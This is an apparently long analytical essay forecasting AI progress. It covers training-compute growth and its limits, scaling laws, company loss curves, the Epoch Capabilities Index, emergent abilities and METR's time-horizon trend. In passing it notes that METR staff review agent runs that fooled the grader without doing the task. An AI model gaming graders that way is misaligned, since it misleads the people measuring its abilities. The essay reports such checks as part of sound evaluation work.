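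Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If the largest run grows four- or fivefold a year and the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run takes a larger share of the stock each year. That share still has a lot of room to grow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that developers use most of their research compute on experiments and on models they never release. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. The 2024 study estimated that one run might eventually use 26%. Growing from 2.5% to 26% would take about three and a half years if runs grow fivefold a year, or five years if they grow fourfold, so the largest run would reach that share between early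 2029 and late 2030. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

Customers could use up spare computing power before developers can use it for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. But customers' spending also pays for new chips, so it is hard to tell whether their demand will slow training or speed it up.

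### Compounding over five years and ten

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it becomes about 3,100 times larger in five years and 9.8 million times larger in ten. The five-year increase is close to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure for 2030. We can estimate what the ten-year increase would require by extending the 2025 report's figures of $200 billion and 10 gigawatts in 2030.

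Chips deliver about 1.3 times more computing power per dollar each year, so fivefold annual growth in computing power should raise training costs 3.8-fold a year. Costs have actually risen only 2.5-fold a year, presumably because developers have also switched to less precise, cheaper arithmetic. The table shows both rates. It assumes that power use keeps growing 2.1-fold a year, its recent rate, and that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 3% a year.

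| | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute compared with 2026 | 3,100 times | 9.8 million times |
| Price of the cluster, rising 2.5-fold a year | $500 billion (0.4% of world output) | $49 trillion (30%) |
| Price of the cluster, rising 3.8-fold a year | $770 billion (0.6%) | $650 trillion (four times world output) |
| Power | 21 gigawatts | 860 gigawatts |

The 2031 column is extreme but not absurd. The largest cloud companies expect to invest almost $700 billion in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI puts the whole industry's investment at close to $1 trillion a year. The 2036 column is much harder to believe. A single cluster would use almost twice as much power as all US power plants produced on average in 2023, and several developers would each want one. The price of one cluster would pass 1% of world output in 2033 at the slower rate of cost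 growth, and in 2032 at the faster rate.

The limit on AI investment could rise. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so an AI that could do most of their work would justify enormous investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an economic model in which the best level of AI investment rises to more than a tenth of world output once a large enough training run can automate all work. But a forecaster who relies on this argument assumes that the AI of the early 2030s will already have transformed the economy, which is close to what the forecast is supposed to establish.

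Suppose instead that training compute grows fivefold a year until 2031, and that developers then spend a constant share of world output on it. If the economy grows 3% a year and chips improve 1.3-fold a year, compute would then grow about 1.34-fold a year. By 2036 it would be about 13,000 times its 2026 level, compared with 9.8 million times if fivefold growth had continued. That is about as much growth as six years at the old rate.

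### Whether better algorithms could fill the gap

Effective compute can keep growing even if training compute grows more slowly, as long as developers learn to use their chips more efficiently. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have to raise efficiency 4.8-fold a year, instead of threefold, to keep effective compute growing 12-fold. If training compute grew only 1.34-fold, they would have to raise efficiency ninefold.

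Whether they could keep up even the threefold rate depends on where past gains came from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared hundreds of models and estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Their method assumes that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. They also tried versions in which the benefit grows with scale, and found that this effect contributed very little.

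Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those gains by removing improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Even with estimates from other research for changes they had not tested, the total was under 100, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

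They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, better-balanced model and data sizes a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at any scale a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,400, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) depends on having a lot of compute.

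If this is right, part of what forecasters have measured as algorithmic progress came from growth in compute. An unchanging transformer design seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, just because developers train it with more compute, but it gains nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer. A slowdown in compute growth would then also slow the efficiency gains, just when developers needed them to speed up.

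The largest network in these experiments had 29 million connections, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so extrapolating to larger models turns small errors in the measured slope into large changes in the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a total of 6,930 to the same research, about twice as much, although the part that doesn't depend on scale is also 2.6. The experiments also leave out changes in training data and everything after 2023, including reasoning models, which by one estimate brought gains equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

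Even if the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, algorithms would still matter once compute levelled off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that new algorithms may then add more ability at a large fixed amount of compute than at a small one, and the amounts available in 2031 will be very large. Researchers have had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they might start finding them under a lasting shortage, as university labs already do to some extent. The same paper argues that even a sudden leap in algorithms, for instance from AI doing the research, would bring only limited gains until developers had enough training compute to use the new algorithms.

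### How long a slowdown would delay things

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated when AI models would reach given time horizons if compute growth slowed. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025, which in their model implies that the two rates are proportional. If yearly growth in compute fell from fourfold to twofold, halving its exponential rate, time horizons would take twice as long to double.

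In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, growth in compute slows after about 2028, and models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the wait falls in the slow period.

As a partial check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since models in a family share their algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. A bigger weakness is the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out any speed-up from more or better researchers, human or AI. The researchers also used a seven-month doubling time, but time horizons have grown faster than that since 2025, so their dates are probably too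 late and less useful than the proportions.

The first premise therefore looks strong over five years. If growth in training compute slowed tomorrow to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, training compute would still be almost 100 times larger by the end of 2031. It would take about two and a half more years to reach the level that fourfold annual growth would have produced by then. Effective compute would be delayed further if efficiency gains slowed too. Only a collapse in investment or a deliberate halt would slow growth much more than this.

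The assumption that inputs will keep growing at today's rate is weak over ten years, because spare chip capacity will probably run out around 2030 and the money a few years later. Inputs will probably still be growing in 2036, but if spending levels off in 2031, forecasts that extend the current trend to 2036 will be too high by a factor of several hundred. Those forecasts can be right only if AI has already greatly changed the world economy by then.

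## How training inputs turn into abilities

Even if training compute grows a thousandfold by 2031, a forecaster still has to work out what the resulting models will be able to do. The second premise of the argument from trends is that more training input lowers pretraining loss and raises general ability, and the third is that general ability predicts particular abilities. Researchers have years of measurements on the second premise, but the evidence for the third is more limited and more mixed.

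### The scaling laws

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. Researchers also report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

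In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by about 11%. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

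Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, which is the square-root rule that Steinhardt used. The finding came from more than 400 models trained at DeepMind. The 2020 experiments had made extra data look less useful than it is because they used the same training schedule for runs of different lengths. DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher but trained on more than four times as much text, for about the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

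Their formula for loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of connections in the network and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

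Chinchilla had 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.163, and the formula gives a total loss of 1.94. If compute grows tenfold, size and data each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The two terms then shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86. The typical probability of the correct next token rises only from 14.4% to 15.5%, but the gains multiply over a text, so the larger model gives a passage of 100 tokens about 1,300 times as much probability as the smaller one does.

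Each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less, about 0.05 for the second and 0.04 for the third. After a thousandfold increase, the formula gives a loss of 1.78. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper, refitted the formula, and got a floor of 1.82, which is higher than 1.78. The two versions' predicted losses differ by 0.04 for Chinchilla and by 0.09 after the thousandfold increase.

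The formula also describes only one way of training. Better algorithms or cleaner data change its constants, and loss can then fall without any growth in compute, so a forecaster who puts the compute of 2031 into the 2022 formula will probably predict too high a loss. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

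### Two companies' loss records

Developers have usually kept their loss figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. For example, a model that has captured what a program does can more easily predict the program's next line.

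OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from work done after pretraining. In 2026 loss fell steeply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took these results as evidence against the common view that pretraining had plateaued.

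*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026), measures the change by fitting a line with one bend to the data. A fitting program adjusts four values to make the gaps between the line and the data as small as possible: the starting height, the slope before the bend, the slope after it, and the date of the bend. The best fit had its bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. The fit excluded the unreleased model.

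Four adjustable values are a lot for about a dozen points, most of which lie before the bend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, gives a ratio of about 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier slope also averages two very different periods, a quick fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then a long flat stretch. Still, the recent fall is far too large to be an accident of the fit. The scaling formula predicts the opposite for steady growth in compute, with each year's fall slightly smaller than the last.

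One explanation for the steep slope is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, on chips it already had. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after the first of the new models, which is enough time for further large training runs, since outsiders estimate that each takes three to four months. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the slope could be steep even if AI did not speed up the research, and it should level off once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

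Anthropic's record partly tests whether OpenAI's sevenfold change came from catching up, since a developer that never stalled should have no catching up to do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, a rate of about 0.043 a year since April. Anthropic used different test data, so these figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress therefore sped up about twofold, and by less if we count only released models. This suggests that catching up accounts for much of OpenAI's change, though perhaps not all of it.

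The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be partly an artefact, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Newer models have also trained on more code, which might help them more on a test made of code than elsewhere. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is somewhat reassuring on this last point. He tested downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three sets of results correlated strongly.

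A forecast depends heavily on which slope it assumes for the fall in loss. OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, loss would reach that range in early 2027 on the recent slope and in 2028 or 2029 on the old one. The recent slope, 0.156 a year, can't continue for five years, because loss would reach zero in the summer of 2031 and OpenAI's models would then predict every token of unseen code with certainty. The fall has to slow down before then, but nobody knows at what level. The formula's floor, E, depends on the text, and Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of four weaknesses of the measure, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

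### What loss leaves out

Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Kaplan's charts pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. The table gives the values that 机器之心 took from the charts.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
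| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost identical. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4.5 clearly had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Loss measures only how well the base model predicts one token at a time, so it doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning at length.

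Ivanov estimated how much recent progress is not reflected in loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each one's release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, interval 35 to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. Ivanov doubts that this necessarily holds for the leading companies' closed models. He also points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, which is calculated from loss, but could still be extremely capable.

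Loss can also bend sharply without a bend in ECI, as OpenAI's did in early 2026. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's score on Anthropic's version of the index rose by 27 points, or about 17 a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 16.6 for the long-run frontier trend. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested in a research note of 5 December that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from that skill and its recent progress mostly from better pretraining, the index could rise steadily even though loss bent. METR presents this as a hypothesis.

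Good evidence supports the first half of the second premise, that more input lowers loss. The second half, that lower loss makes models more able, is true but incomplete. Models also become more able in other ways, and for nearly three years at OpenAI those mattered more than lower loss.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks are poor rulers for long trends. Besides saturating at the top, they cannot separate models that are too weak for them. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

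score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula matched the scores as closely as possible. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models and tests connect them.

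Only differences on such a scale are meaningful, so the researchers fixed it by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's ability was then 1.60, which corresponds to 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5's was 2.65, which corresponds to 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of about 2 and a steep slope, GPT-4 would score near the bottom and GPT-5 near the top. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers and sets GPT-5 at 150. On this version, Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5, a little below Anthropic's figure of 149.

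The best models' ability had been growing by 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers extended this trend by three years and projected an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, a gain similar to repeating the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 three times. They converted the projection into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval is wide partly because an error of only 0.1 units in ability changes the converted time horizon by about 45%.

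They call the forecast naive because it leaves out what drives the trend and would fail if those drivers weakened. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which they say is plainly false but useful. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models have done well on them so far, and new data could shift the scale.

The index's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist breaks this down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that the speed-up came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. A forecaster who fits a line to the best score of any company can therefore mistake a change of leader for a change in the whole field. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three of four measures of ability but not in WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts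 to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of work, which may be why progress there did not speed up.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The third premise would be seriously weakened if abilities appeared without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that many do. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved abruptly.

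Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. More than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. Suppose a model must get every digit of a five-digit sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong digits, GPT-3's improvement with size looked smooth. On larger test sets, small models that had seemed to have no ability did slightly better than chance.

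The index formula produces the same kind of jump. It sets the *log-odds* of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal to α(C − D), so the log-odds rise in a straight line whenever ability does. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope α of 4, if ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the log-odds grow by 2.2 a year.

| Year | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.5 | 0.4% |
| 1 | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| 2 | −1.1 | 25% |
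| 3 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 96% |

The middle column changes at a constant rate, but someone watching the scores would see an ability that hardly exists in year 1 and is mostly there in year 3. Extending the first two scores in a straight line gives 7% for year 2, while doing the same with their log-odds gives the correct figure of 25%.

In practice the forecaster may not have the first two log-odds. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 0.4% will fail all of them about two times in three. The log-odds of a score of zero are minus infinity, so the forecaster can't calculate a slope to extrapolate. Erdil bases his objection to extrapolation on this flat stretch of scores. A better scoring rule removes it only when someone can measure partial success, which is easy for digits in a sum and much harder for a research project.

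The reply also doesn't settle every case. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models performed no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. And a user who needs the sum to be right gets little from four correct digits out of five, so for that user the jump is real even if accuracy on each digit improved smoothly.

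Some researchers have predicted particular abilities in advance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. The researchers extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, for much the same reason as in the example above. They grouped the problems by difficulty and left out the 15 hardest. Most of the predictions were accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method could not have covered problems that all the small models failed.

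In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability will appear as models grow. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They then estimated when it would appear without extra training, based on how much the small models had needed. In the best cases, the predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. At recent growth rates, that is about one year's warning.

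### The general level and the particular skill

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) compares forecasts of average scores with forecasts of scores on individual tasks. Across a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were typically off by 18 points, though still better than chance. Averaging removes much of the error because a model that does unexpectedly badly on one task often does unexpectedly well on another.

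Results from the index fit this pattern. When the researchers used a model's general ability to estimate its scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, the estimates explained about 71% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. Claude models scored higher than estimated at fixing bugs and lower at working out where a photo was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The formula had also been fitted to these same scores, from existing models, so this was an easier test than predicting a new skill several years ahead.

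When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). Researchers noticed only afterwards that the breakthroughs in mathematics came at about 0.76. Pachocki has made a forecast in advance for 0.70 to 0.68, but he doesn't name the abilities he expects, so it will be hard to say whether he was right.

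The general level is therefore easier to predict than a given skill, but less informative. Anthropic's best released model scored 179 on the company's version of the index in late 2026. If scores keep rising by 16.6 points a year, the best model at the end of 2031 will score about 260, an improvement nearly four times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Nobody can say what a model with that score could do, because that score is probably far beyond the difficulty of every existing benchmark. To forecast whether it could run a chemistry laboratory or manage a building site, we would need a record of how models have done at that work or very similar work.

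## Extending the trend in task length, and what it says about real work

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time, which is easier for an employer to understand than an index score of 260. This is probably why it became the most cited trend in AI forecasting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart contains only test results, so it supports that conclusion only if those results carry over to real work, which is the fourth premise of the argument from trends.

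### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The easiest tasks take a few seconds. Among the longest is a 30-hour task, described in Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), to fix the program that steers a robot with slipping wheels.

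An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program grades the attempts, and METR's staff look for any that fooled the grader without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the length of a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and α and β are the fitted values. The larger β is, the faster p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 80%.

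Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and β is 0.6. It then completes 95% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 5.4-hour tasks and 23% of 108-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Both horizons come from the same two fitted values, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limitations that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. The extra successes flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the model's estimated success on shorter tasks.

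A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

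The human times also come from people who are new to the task. An employee who already knows a program can often change it much faster than a newcomer, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

### Three estimates of the doubling time

METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By Lee's figures, GPT-2 could do tasks that take people two seconds, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in 2023, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, revised its task set and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about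 3.6 months.

| Published | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original set | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Revised set of 228 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | New set with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These figures come from different periods and different tasks, so comparing them doesn't reliably show steady acceleration. When METR joined its revised results to its old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or a little over six months. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened the revised figure from 131 days to 89, or about 2.9 months, which is shorter than the 3.6 months METR reported ten months later.

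The choice of tasks also affected the measured trend. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that this slightly changes the trend it measures.

Progress seems to have sped up around 2024, whichever tasks METR uses. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, but the November figure still implies tenfold growth a year.

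### From 27 hours to millions of work-years

A 3.6-month doubling time gives 16.7 doublings in five years, which multiplies the time horizon by about 104,000. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would then grow to 2.8 million hours by November 2031, or 1,400 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. The table shows the same calculation for the other doubling times.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon in November 2031 | 50% horizon in November 2036 |
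|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1,400 work-years | 146 million work-years |
| 131 days | 210 work-years | 3.3 million work-years |
| 7 months | 5 work-years | 2,000 work-years |

A model with a horizon of five work-years, about the length of a doctorate, could complete about half of the software projects that would take one skilled person five years.

A 1,400-year task is harder to describe. A company with 280 engineers does that much work in five years, but METR counts work as a single task only if people can't trivially split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Large projects contain many pieces that people do in parallel, so the total number of hours is a poor measure of how hard a project is for AI. A horizon of a year or two might be enough for a project of 1,400 work-years if copies of a model could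 coordinate well, but even a much longer horizon might not help if they couldn't.

A working life of 40 years comes to 80,000 hours, and hardly anyone has ever spent longer than that on one task. Beyond that length, there is no human time to compare a model with. The 3.6-month trend reaches 80,000 hours in spring 2030 and the 7-month trend in summer 2033. The figure of 146 million work-years is roughly the work that everyone employed in the United States does in a year. At most, it could mean that task length had stopped limiting what models can do in software.

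METR would start having trouble checking the trend well before then. It pays people at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so a single attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost at least $100,000. The attempt would also take a year, during which the best models' horizon would grow tenfold on the 3.6-month trend. Models would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in autumn 2028 on that trend and in summer 2030 on the 7-month trend.

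People also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should therefore compare models with the success rates of the people it timed, instead of using a fixed 50% threshold at every task length. The post suggests, with a lot of uncertainty, that models will reach human level by that standard in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives these success rates little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks. But if models become more reliable than people at every task length, a horizon defined by comparison with people would be infinite, and a doubling time could no longer describe progress.

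The past data also don't settle what shape the curve will have. METR finds that exponential growth fits much better than a straight line. It doesn't try to fit an S-shaped curve because growth has not yet slowed, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

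### Weaknesses in the measurements

METR's revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The original set had fewer than half as many long tasks, but METR had timed people on six of them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November set has longer tasks, again mostly with estimated times.

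With so few hard tasks, one result can move an estimate a lot. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also matter more. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). For these reasons, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

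The old and new figures are not directly comparable. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean that horizons doubled about every eight months, less than half as fast as METR reports. This probably isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the new tasks may be harder for their length and the February figure may have been too high.

The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with human times treated as uncertain instead of exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

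If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. An error by a factor of 2.3 would therefore shift the date of a milestone by only about four months on the 3.6-month trend, or eight on the 7-month trend. An error that grows with task length matters more because it changes the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR did, its times for long tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than its figures show.

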